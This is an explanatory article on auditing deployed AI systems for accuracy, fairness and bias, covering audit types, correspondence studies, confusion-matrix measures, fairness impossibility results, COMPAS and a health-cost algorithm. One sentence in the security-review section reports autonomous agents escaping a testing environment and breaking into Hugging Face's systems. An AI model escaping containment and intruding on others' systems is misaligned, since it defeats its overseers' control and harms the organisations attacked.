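# Auditing deployed AI systems for accuracy, fairness and bias, and the overlap with security review

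## What is an audit of a deployed AI system, and who carries it out?

In an algorithmic audit, an auditor measures how a working AI system treats people, compares the result with a stated standard, and reports it to someone who can act on it. Journalists, academics, regulators, consultancies and the companies that own the systems carry out these audits, on products ranging from hiring software to face recognition. Many audits test for discrimination, but they can also test accuracy, privacy or safety. Much of the method comes from social scientists, who were sending testers to landlords and fictitious CVs to employers long before software made rental and hiring decisions.

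### A hiring tool and its parts

Suppose an employer receives thousands of applications a month and buys a tool to sort them. The vendor has used a computer to derive a rule for scoring applicants from records of past applicants, including which of them did well in the job. This rule is the model, which takes a CV and produces a score. The employer then chooses a threshold score below which it rejects applicants, connects the tool to its recruitment website, and tells its recruiters what to do with the remaining applicants. The deployed system is the model in real use, together with the data, threshold, software and people around it.

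Auditors and owners have disagreed over this distinction. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in which Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored the 99% confidence threshold it recommends for public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used the product's default of 80%, which customers were likely to leave in place. The two sides were discussing different deployed systems built on the same model. The paper argues that an audit is most useful when it tests actual conditions of use rather than ideal ones, which seems right, since any wrongful arrests would happen under actual conditions.

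Accuracy is the share of a system's predictions that are correct. Because it averages over everybody, it can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a tool assesses 900 men and 100 women, and judges 95% of the men correctly but only 60% of the women, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a credit model can maximise total profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect lenders' past refusal to serve certain neighbourhoods.

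Bias has a statistical meaning and a legal one. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes statistical bias as a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which balances out on average. US courts look for disparate treatment, where someone is treated worse because of a trait such as race or sex, or disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. A tool can pass the statistical test and still be open to legal challenge. For example, if managers used to promote men over equally able women, a model that accurately predicts their promotions will also favour men, and comparing its predictions with the records will show no error.

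Protected groups are those, such as a sex or race category, that the law or the audit's own standard shields from worse treatment. An auditor calls a system fair if it shows no difference between these groups on a chosen measure, such as the share of applicants it recommends or how often it wrongly rejects good ones. These measures can conflict, so a report that calls a system fair is of little use unless it names the measure.

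### What makes an assessment an audit

People use the word "audit" loosely. In 2021, Vecchione and colleagues observed that almost any empirical study of an algorithm could count as an audit. Older auditing fields use stricter definitions. The *Audit* entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), based on the international quality standard ISO 9000:2015, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria, carried out by people who are not responsible for what they examine. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) apply much the same idea to AI and add that the assessment must serve accountability by informing a judgement with consequences for the technology.

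An audit needs an object, a standard, evidence, and someone the auditor answers to. For a hiring tool, the object might be the version one employer used last year, and the standard could be a limit on the gap between men's and women's chances of selection. The evidence could be a log of the tool's decisions, and the auditor might answer to a city regulator.

A benchmark test runs a model on a fixed set of problems and produces a score, which lets developers compare one model with another. Unlike an audit, it often doesn't examine a system in use, and usually nobody has to respond to a bad result. Birhane and colleagues made a similar distinction when they decided which academic papers to count. They left out studies of fairness in the abstract and studies of hypothetical models that the researchers had trained themselves. They did accept tests of stand-ins for deployed systems, such as an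 audit of Proctorio, a company that monitors students during online exams, which tested the open-source software on which the commercial product was built.

An impact assessment is broader and vaguer than an audit. According to Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, the organisation itself usually conducts one, as an open-ended inquiry into what a system might do to people and what trade-offs its makers accepted. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the difference is that an effective external audit has to reach a determined outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that other people can act on it.

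Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation conforms to a standard. An audit may provide the basis for it, but the certificate is only as meaningful as the standard. Raji and colleagues cite audits of companies' environmental and social conduct, where criteria are so diffuse that certificates risk becoming "cheap talk". They also describe how Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under what it called the ACLU's methodology. At the time, the company faced legal action in several jurisdictions over how it had obtained its photographs of faces, which an accuracy test does not assess.

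### First-, second- and third-party audits

In a first-party audit, the system's owner audits it in-house. In-house auditors can read the code, see the data and talk directly to the engineers who could fix a problem. The standard example is Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022, *Who Audits the Auditors?*). The public heard about it in 2018, which was unusual, since owners seldom publish such results or disclose whether they followed the recommendations. In-house auditors also work for the people they might embarrass. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers after it blocked publication of their critiques of large language models, which were becoming central to its product plans.

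In a second-party audit, the auditor is a contractor or customer of the system's owner. A public agency that tests software for bias before buying it audits as a customer. Contractors include specialist firms and, as *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) notes, the "big four" accounting and consulting companies. Contractors can get deep access without being employees, but the client pays them and often decides what the public sees.

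Even a competent audit can be presented misleadingly, as two audits of hiring products show. Academics working as contractors for pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results in full. Other researchers protested in an open letter when pymetrics marketed the study as a third-party audit, because the company had funded it and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, hired the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings, and Costanza-Chock and colleagues add that the company put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The pymetrics audit was much more open than HireVue's, but calling it a third-party audit was still misleading.

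In a third-party audit, someone independent of the owner examines the system. The best-known example is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. It found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants. Outsiders choose their own targets and publish what they find, but they have poor access to the system and little protection if the company retaliates or disputes their method.

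Researchers draw these boundaries differently. Raji and colleagues use "third party" for an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, and their example is a non-profit that Facebook engaged to study its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo a yearly audit by what *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) calls an independent auditing organisation, yet Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they have a contract with the platform. Because usage varies, it is safer to ask who chose the auditor, who paid, who set the questions and who controls publication than to rely on the label. Proposals for making paid auditors more independent mostly address those points. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* lists several, including a ban on selling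 other services to the audited company, legal liability for false assurance, and selection of the auditor by government.

### From matched applicants to online platforms

Audits for discrimination predate AI systems. In the 1940s and 1950s, before US law protected civil rights, civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination because information was their main means of persuasion. In the 1970s, the US housing department sponsored large audits in which real people went through a home search. These audits showed widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers.

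Two testers are still different people, however carefully researchers match them for age, dress and manner. Because both know the purpose of the study, they may also act in ways that produce the expected result, and sending them is expensive. A correspondence audit avoids these problems by submitting written applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran the most famous one. They answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs, and assigned each a distinctively white or distinctively African-American name at random. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 CVs to get one callback, those with African-American names about 15. The white name was worth as much as eight extra years of experience. Because chance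 alone decided which CV got which name, the names must have caused the gap, and no comparison of real applicants could have established that, since employers always know things about applicants that researchers do not. (A name might signal social class as well as race; the authors checked this and found little sign of it.)

Measuring only callbacks misses any discrimination later in the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 hiring discrimination studies, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback. An audit that checks only a hiring tool's scores would likewise miss any discrimination in what recruiters do with the shortlist.

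In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using this method on internet platforms. As a warning, they cited SABRE, an airline booking system whose owner, American Airlines, had arranged the search results to favour its own flights. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system for this reason. They outlined five audit designs: reading the code, surveying users, collecting results automatically, creating fake users in software, and recruiting real people as testers. They preferred the last, partly because the others were either uninformative or legally risky.

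They also saw that the politics of auditing would change. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no individual landlord mattered much. Auditing a search engine means accusing a single named company, such as Google, that has lawyers to defend it. This makes the audit closer to investigative reporting or a prosecution than to a survey.

Companies took up auditing in the years that followed. By 2022, Facebook, Microsoft, Google and Twitter all had internal audit teams, and the market for specialist auditors was growing, though the field was still small. That year, Costanza-Chock and colleagues sent a survey to contacts at 189 organisations with some connection to auditing. They received 152 replies, and only 56 of those respondents had ever taken part in an audit of an AI system. Laws have since added to demand. New York City, California and the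 EU now require audits or related assessments, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

### Which audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues conducted the widest survey of early AI auditing. Its academic sample covers 2018 to 2022, so it is now a historical record. They compared 341 academic studies with work from six other domains: journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consulting agencies and companies' own published audit reports. For each, they asked what motivated the audit, how the auditors carried it out, and what changed as a result.

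Audits by journalists had the most effect. Work by ProPublica and The Markup, a news outlet that specialises in data investigations, contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. It also contributed to the withdrawal of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich, urban patients. Civil society groups were also effective, often through the courts. The ACLU, for example, won an injunction in Idaho against algorithmic cuts to welfare for people with developmental disabilities. Among the law firms, the non-profit Foxglove helped end the use of a British visa-sorting algorithm and the algorithm that graded school-leavers' exams in 2020, but there is little public evidence that firms auditing for paying clients had any effect. Regulators that could levy fines, such as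 the UK's data protection office, did so.

Academic audits mostly ended with a publication. The most notable exception was *Gender Shades* (2018), a study of commercial face analysis products that led to improvements in the systems it tested. Among academic audits of specific products, models and algorithms, some form of the word "bias" appeared in about a third of the abstracts and "accountability" in 14%.

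According to the survey, effective audits were distinguished more by how specific they were than by the type of auditor or the timing. An audit that named one product, one harm and one demand was harder to dismiss. The ORCAA audit of HireVue was too general to support any particular allegation, and HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

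The ranking deserves some caution because the academic sample included hundreds of conference papers, good and bad, while the journalism sample came from two of the most prominent outlets in the field, chosen partly for their prominence. Ordinary newspaper stories about algorithms would surely have looked worse. The survey also left out journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, where some of the more influential academic audits might appear, and scholarly work can take years to have an effect. The point about specificity is better supported because it holds within the domains as well as between them.

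### Security review, and why people compare it with auditing

A security review examines whether an adversary could make a system fail, leak information or serve a purpose its owner didn't intend. The reviewer starts with a threat model, which is a description of who might attack, with what access and why. The reviewer then looks for vulnerabilities, the conditions that would let such an attacker violate the system's security policy.

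For the hiring tool, a fairness auditor would check whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. A security reviewer would test whether an applicant could raise their score by hiding text in a CV, or access other people's applications. Both are looking for failures that the owner has missed or does not want to publish, and they tend to face the same obstacles. Sandvig and colleagues noted in 2014 that automated collection of data from a website could breach the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law that security researchers already feared for the same reason. Some organisations do both kinds of work. The Citizen Lab, one of the civil society auditors in the 2024 survey, investigates security flaws and spyware as well as biometric surveillance.

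The dispute over independence has carried over too. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and only one outside investigation followed. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report.

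## Which numbers measure accuracy and fairness, and why do they conflict?

Nearly every measure of accuracy or fairness comes from a small table called a confusion matrix, which sorts people by what a system decided about them and what turned out to be true. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply through the hiring tool, and the employer knows which of them would do the job well. Those who would are the positives. The tool flags some applicants for an interview and rejects the rest.

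| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Good applicants rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Poor applicants flagged (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Poor applicants rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |

Half of group A would do the job well, compared with a fifth of group B. These shares are the groups' base rates, and the difference between them causes most of the conflicts between measures described below.

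| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ everyone | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Selection rate | Flagged ÷ everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Rejected positives ÷ all positives | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Flagged negatives ÷ all negatives | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Flagged positives ÷ all flagged | 0.80 | 0.80 |

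Accuracy can mislead even within a single group: a tool that rejected everyone in group B would still be 80% accurate there.

People often confuse the false positive rate and the positive predictive value, which both depend on the number of wrong flags. In group B, the tool wrongly flags 40 applicants. They make up 5% of the 800 poor applicants, so the false positive rate is 5%, and 20% of the 200 flagged applicants, so the positive predictive value is 80%. A poor applicant therefore has a 5% chance of getting an interview, while a recruiter can expect 20% of interviews to be with poor applicants.

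The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, which gives 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, for group B. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, so this tool fails badly. The ratio has some odd properties, though. If a flag led to jail instead of an interview, the favourable decision would be the absence of a flag, and group A would have the low ratio (0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625). Selection rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.5, while 99% and 98%, which are just as far apart, give 0.99. The ratio also leaves out people who never applied. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, imagine an employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants. Its ratio is perfect, even if its reputation has put most women off applying.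 (With only two women, chance matters too, which is why auditors use significance tests.)

A score that estimates each applicant's chance of success is calibrated within groups if, in each group, about 70% of the applicants who score 70% succeed, and the same holds for other scores. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser definition, which only requires that applicants with the same score succeed at the same rate in every group. Applying a threshold to a calibrated score can still produce predictive values that differ between groups. Suppose every applicant flagged for scoring above the threshold has a score of either 60% or 90%. If most of the flagged men score 90% and most of the flagged women score 60%, the flags will be right more often for men.

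Each fairness criterion requires different numbers to be equal across groups, and several criteria have more than one name.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Does the hiring tool meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, or demographic parity | Selection rate | No |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | Yes |
| Error rate balance, or equalized odds | False positive rate and false negative rate | No |
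| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | Yes |
| Calibration | Share of positives at each score | Unknown without the scores |

Some sources, such as *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, define equal opportunity by the true positive rate. This is equivalent to defining it by the false negative rate, because the two rates add up to one.

### Why the criteria conflict

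A better tool could not necessarily meet all these criteria, for reasons of arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN positives, and the system finds a share (1 − FNR) of them, so it makes (1 − FNR)pN correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N negatives gives the false positive rate:

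FPR = (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the share of applicants who are good. In both groups, (1 − PPV)/PPV is 0.25 and 1 − FNR is 0.8. But p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rates must be 0.20 and 0.05. Group A has a larger share of good applicants, so the tool flags a larger share of that group as good. The same fraction of flags is wrong in both groups, so group A has more wrong flags and fewer poor applicants relative to its size, which makes its false positive rate higher.

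Chouldechova used this identity to prove that when base rates differ, a system with equal predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two exceptions, equal base rates and a perfect classifier. The identity also allows a third, though few real systems come close to it. A system that never flags anyone wrongly has a predictive value of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, however many positives it misses.

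*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for scores. Its three conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that positives have the same average score in both groups, and that negatives do too. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

To see why, let x be the average score of the negatives and y that of the positives, and suppose each is the same in both groups. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). For given x and y, only one value of p satisfies this equation, so both groups must have the same base rate unless x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. This holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with human judges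 would not remove the conflict.

Statistical parity does not resolve the conflict either. If the hiring tool had to flag 350 people from each group, at least 150 of the flags in group B would be wrong, because group B has only 200 good applicants. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), earlier work showed that any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ.

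These theorems concern exact equality, but an auditor may be content with small gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either the system's predictions must be close to perfect or the groups' base rates must be close to equal. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) examines how large the gaps have to be in practice. For a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, it adds the miscalibration by group to the gaps in average score among positives and among negatives, giving more weight to places where both groups are well represented. This sum always equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. For example, group A makes up 71% of the good applicants and 38% of the poor ones, so the multiplier is 0.33.

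An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one measure to another. The total rises when accuracy falls and drops when prediction improves. Elzayn and Goldin cite 2023 experiments by Bell and colleagues, in which models could often approximately meet several criteria if small violations were tolerated, especially when the models were accurate. This makes the impossibility results less alarming than they first sound. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel out in Elzayn and Goldin's sum, so a small total can hide large gaps.

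### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a reoffending score that Northpointe sold and US courts used. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and searched court records for new arrests within two years. They calculated error rates for 7,214 defendants, counting any score above 4 as higher risk.

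| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those with no new arrest (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those with a new arrest (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those labelled higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

In May 2016, ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion. The company argued that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races, as the predictive values show. Both sides' figures were roughly correct. Given those base rates and similar predictive values, the identity above makes some gap in error rates unavoidable.

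Northpointe also objected to the threshold, since counting medium scores as higher risk inflates false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* points out that Northpointe's own user guide recommended grouping medium and high scores. When only high scores were counted, the gap grew, and Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to have the label. ProPublica's answer on base rates was weaker. It said that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score even after it controlled for reoffending, criminal history, age and sex. But controlling for reoffending means comparing people with the same outcome, and unequal base rates produce gaps in that comparison. ProPublica also claimed that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, which its own figures contradict (59%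 for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants). It had misread a likelihood ratio, which measures how much a label changes the odds of reoffending. The resulting odds also depend on the group's base rate.

Neither side noticed a mistake in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had left out people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had reoffended, so the sample had 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers the base rates to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the predictive values to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates stay the same, since they depend only on people who didn't reoffend, and the false negative rates hardly change. The racial gap in errors therefore remains, but the score looks worse for both groups, because nearly half of the higher-risk labels were wrong.

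Chouldechova calculated that if a higher-risk label added a year in prison, the gap in false positive rates would make the average Black defendant who would not reoffend serve about two and a half months more than the average white defendant who would not. She found that the gap persisted among defendants with few previous offences and among those facing only misdemeanour charges. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk label that white defendants had, and still 1.72 times after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. Northpointe had a good answer to the claim that its labels meant different things for different races, but a much weaker one for the Black defendants whom the score wrongly labelled.

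### Choosing by the cost of each error

A common response to this conflict is to choose the criterion based on the harm each kind of mistake causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a medical screening test that only triggers a second look. Missed cases matter most there, so false negative rates should be equal across groups. In detention decisions, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, so false positive rates should be equal. When a doctor reads a score against a single threshold, calibration matters most, because otherwise the same score means different things for different patients.

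The right fairness criterion for a score can depend on how the score is used. Chouldechova mentions the PCRA, a US federal risk score meant to support efforts to reduce reoffending. A high PCRA score may bring help instead of punishment, so the people who miss out are those wrongly rated as low risk.

Choosing a criterion also means accepting its drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, instead of 28%, to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping the predictive values equal. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, which a court could do by setting a separate threshold for each race. The difference would only need to be modest, but US courts might well call separate thresholds disparate treatment because they treat people differently by race.

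People also disagree about the costs. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone who would not reoffend. A defendant in jail awaiting trial would presumably put the ratio lower. We can use mathematics to work out what each criterion gives up, but not to decide whose costs should count. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend a way of resolving the conflict.

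Other researchers try to avoid the choice. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who calibrate the scores and then equalise the error rates of the decisions people make from them. This is possible under certain conditions because one criterion applies to the scores and the other to the decisions. The paper itself drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people decide whether to break a rule partly based on how the system will treat them, changing the system changes the base rates, and some designs can then achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive values. This seems more promising for tax enforcement than for hiring, where few applicants can choose to be good at the job. Even in tax enforcement, the designer would need to know how people respond to the system.

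### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A more basic reply is to ask whether the system is predicting the right thing. All the measures above except the selection rate and impact ratio compare a decision with a recorded outcome, so they cannot detect bias in the record itself, as with the promotions that favoured men over equally able women.

ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, for example, could only count arrests. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many of the people counted as non-reoffenders may have reoffended without getting caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the two groups' error rates are not comparable.

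Giving a model more information about each person can make this worse, according to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024). Imagine two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. The police are more likely to arrest that person again. But where there are more police, it takes fewer crimes to build up a given record, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes than the other. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, adding it to the model will improve predictions of arrest and worsen predictions of crime. An auditor who checked the model against arrest records would prefer the version that is worse at predicting crime. The paper demonstrates this with data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies, but the crimes are simulated because nobody has a complete record of them.

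*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

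The software predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year about equally well for both races. At the median score, those costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration against cost would have passed the software. But the programme was meant to help patients with complex health needs, and at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Diagnoses depend partly on seeing a doctor, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

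This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients, by an average of $1,801 a year for people with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport, competing demands from work, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. The software did not use race as an input, but even an accurate prediction of cost would understate Black patients' needs. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

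The researchers also trained models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions could still identify patients with high costs. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the top 3% by predicted cost. Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

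*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that this software would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is reliable and well measured. Adjusting the thresholds would also have missed the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the problem only because they had a second, better measure of need, which most auditors lack.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

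Group measures compare averages, so a system can satisfy them and still treat two similar people differently. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar decisions, but it is hard to decide who counts as similar. Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider individual fairness measures useful for exploring particular cases but hard to turn into an audit of a whole system. A compromise is to compare selection rates within subgroups, such as loan applicants with similar finances.

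A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Correspondence audits test a simple version of this by changing the name on a CV. But an applicant born into a different group might also have had different schooling, a different address and a different work history. A full test needs a causal model of these effects, and auditors cannot tell which model is right from data on past decisions alone.

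Equal selection rates can also result from unfair treatment that cancels out. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The proposed test trains a second model to guess each person's group from how much each feature contributed to their score. If the guesses are better than chance, the system is treating the groups differently even though their selection rates match.

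### How tools can disagree about one model

Many auditors rely on software packages that come with their own measures and thresholds. To see how much the choice matters, Galdon Clavell and colleagues trained decision trees on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then applied two free toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas, with the settings from each toolkit's online demonstration, and also calculated the impact ratio that New York City's audit law uses.

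IBM's toolkit gave conflicting results for ethnicity. The model predicted high earnings for about 20% of white people and 13% of everyone else. The difference between those rates, 0.072, was within the toolkit's threshold, so it reported no bias. But it did report bias in their ratio, which was 1.56, or 0.64 with the smaller rate on top, well outside the threshold for ratios. Aequitas also failed the model on this ratio, and on the ratio of false positive rates. IBM's error measures, which use differences, showed no bias.

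The impact ratio in the paper's simulated deployment data also failed, at 0.614. The paper gives a ratio of 0.369 for the training data, but this is probably a mistake, because both toolkits produced 0.64 from the same data. Two of the three authors also work for Eticas, which develops a competing audit tool. Their own method added a check on the data, which showed that recorded incomes differed between groups even more than the model's predictions did. The method also found that men and white people were overrepresented in the dataset, but this compared people from 1994 with the US population in the 2020 census.

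## What are the steps of a regular audit?

Different measures and toolkits can give conflicting results for the same model, so an auditor should choose the standard before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor or the client can pick a measure that the system passes. The order of the other steps matters too, because an auditor has to know what belongs to the system before requesting the right records, and whoever repairs a fault first needs some idea of its cause.

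| Step | What it produces | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the boundary | A map of the model, software, data and people | Owner and vendor, each for their own part |
| State the standard and groups | A plan naming the measures, limits and groups | Auditor and whoever ordered the audit |
| Gather documents and decision records | An evidence file, with a list of what is missing | Owner |
| Measure accuracy, overall and by group | Results with sample sizes | Auditor |
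| Look for causes | Likely causes, with the evidence for each | Auditor |
| Report | Findings and an opinion | Auditor |
| Agree repairs | A plan with names and deadlines | An executive who can change or stop the system |
| Test again | A comparison of results before and after | Auditor |
| Set the next date | A date, and events that would bring it forward | Owner and auditor |

The field has no agreed rule on who signs what, so the last column offers a sensible division in which people sign for what they know or control. The owner signs for the evidence, for example, because an auditor can rarely tell from the outside whether a log is complete.

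### Working through the steps

Suppose the employer in the earlier example orders an audit of its hiring tool. The first step is to decide what the audit covers. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) distinguishes the model, the software around it, and the wider process, which includes how people use the result. Galdon Clavell wrote the checklist for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, but it does not necessarily reflect the Board's official position. For the hiring tool, the process includes the recruiters. The auditor can draft a map of these parts, which the developers then complete and correct.

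The standard might be an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and a maximum gap in false negative rates, for men and women, for each ethnic group, and for combinations such as older women. The auditor then asks for documents. The checklist has well over a hundred questions, many tied to articles of the EU's data protection law, and an auditor following it would request:

- a history of the tool's versions, with the settings used to train each one
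- contracts showing whether the vendor or the employer is responsible for each stage
- the sources of the training data, and the reasons for choosing them
- the thresholds for interpreting scores, and any uses the developers advise against
- known false positive and false negative rates
- logs of the tool's behaviour, past incidents and the procedure for human intervention

If a key document, such as an impact assessment, does not exist, the auditor records the owner's justification. The checklist also suggests an optional adversarial audit, in which the auditor collects results independently, for instance by submitting fake profiles. This partly checks whether the owner's answers were complete and accurate.

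Suppose the measurements show that good female applicants miss out on interviews more often than good male ones. The cause could be the data, the target, the threshold or the recruiters, and each calls for a different comparison. If women and men with the same score get interviews at different rates, the recruiters are probably treating them differently. If lowering the threshold slightly removes most of the gap, many good female applicants must be scoring just below it. If the vendor trained the model to predict past promotions, the auditor can ask for a version trained on another measure of good work and see whether the gap shrinks. If the training records contain few women, the scores may be less accurate for them.

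The checklist calls for an internal report, which the owner need not publish, and a public one. The public report describes the system, the method and the repairs, and includes a proposal for how often to repeat the audit and which measures to use. Galdon Clavell writes that algorithmic auditors, unlike financial auditors, propose solutions and monitor whether the owner carries them out. This is practical because the auditor often understands the fault best, but an auditor who designed a repair has a reason to conclude that it worked. It would be safer for someone else to run the second test, or at least check it. That test should use new records and cover every measure in the plan, because a repair can reduce unfairness on one measure while increasing it on another.

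### An internal and an external framework

Step-by-step auditing inside AI companies goes back to a framework by Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google. Their paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, argued that outside audits usually come too late, after a product has harmed people. It proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit each product before launch, in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The documents from each stage make up the audit report, and the company may decide to abandon the product as a result.

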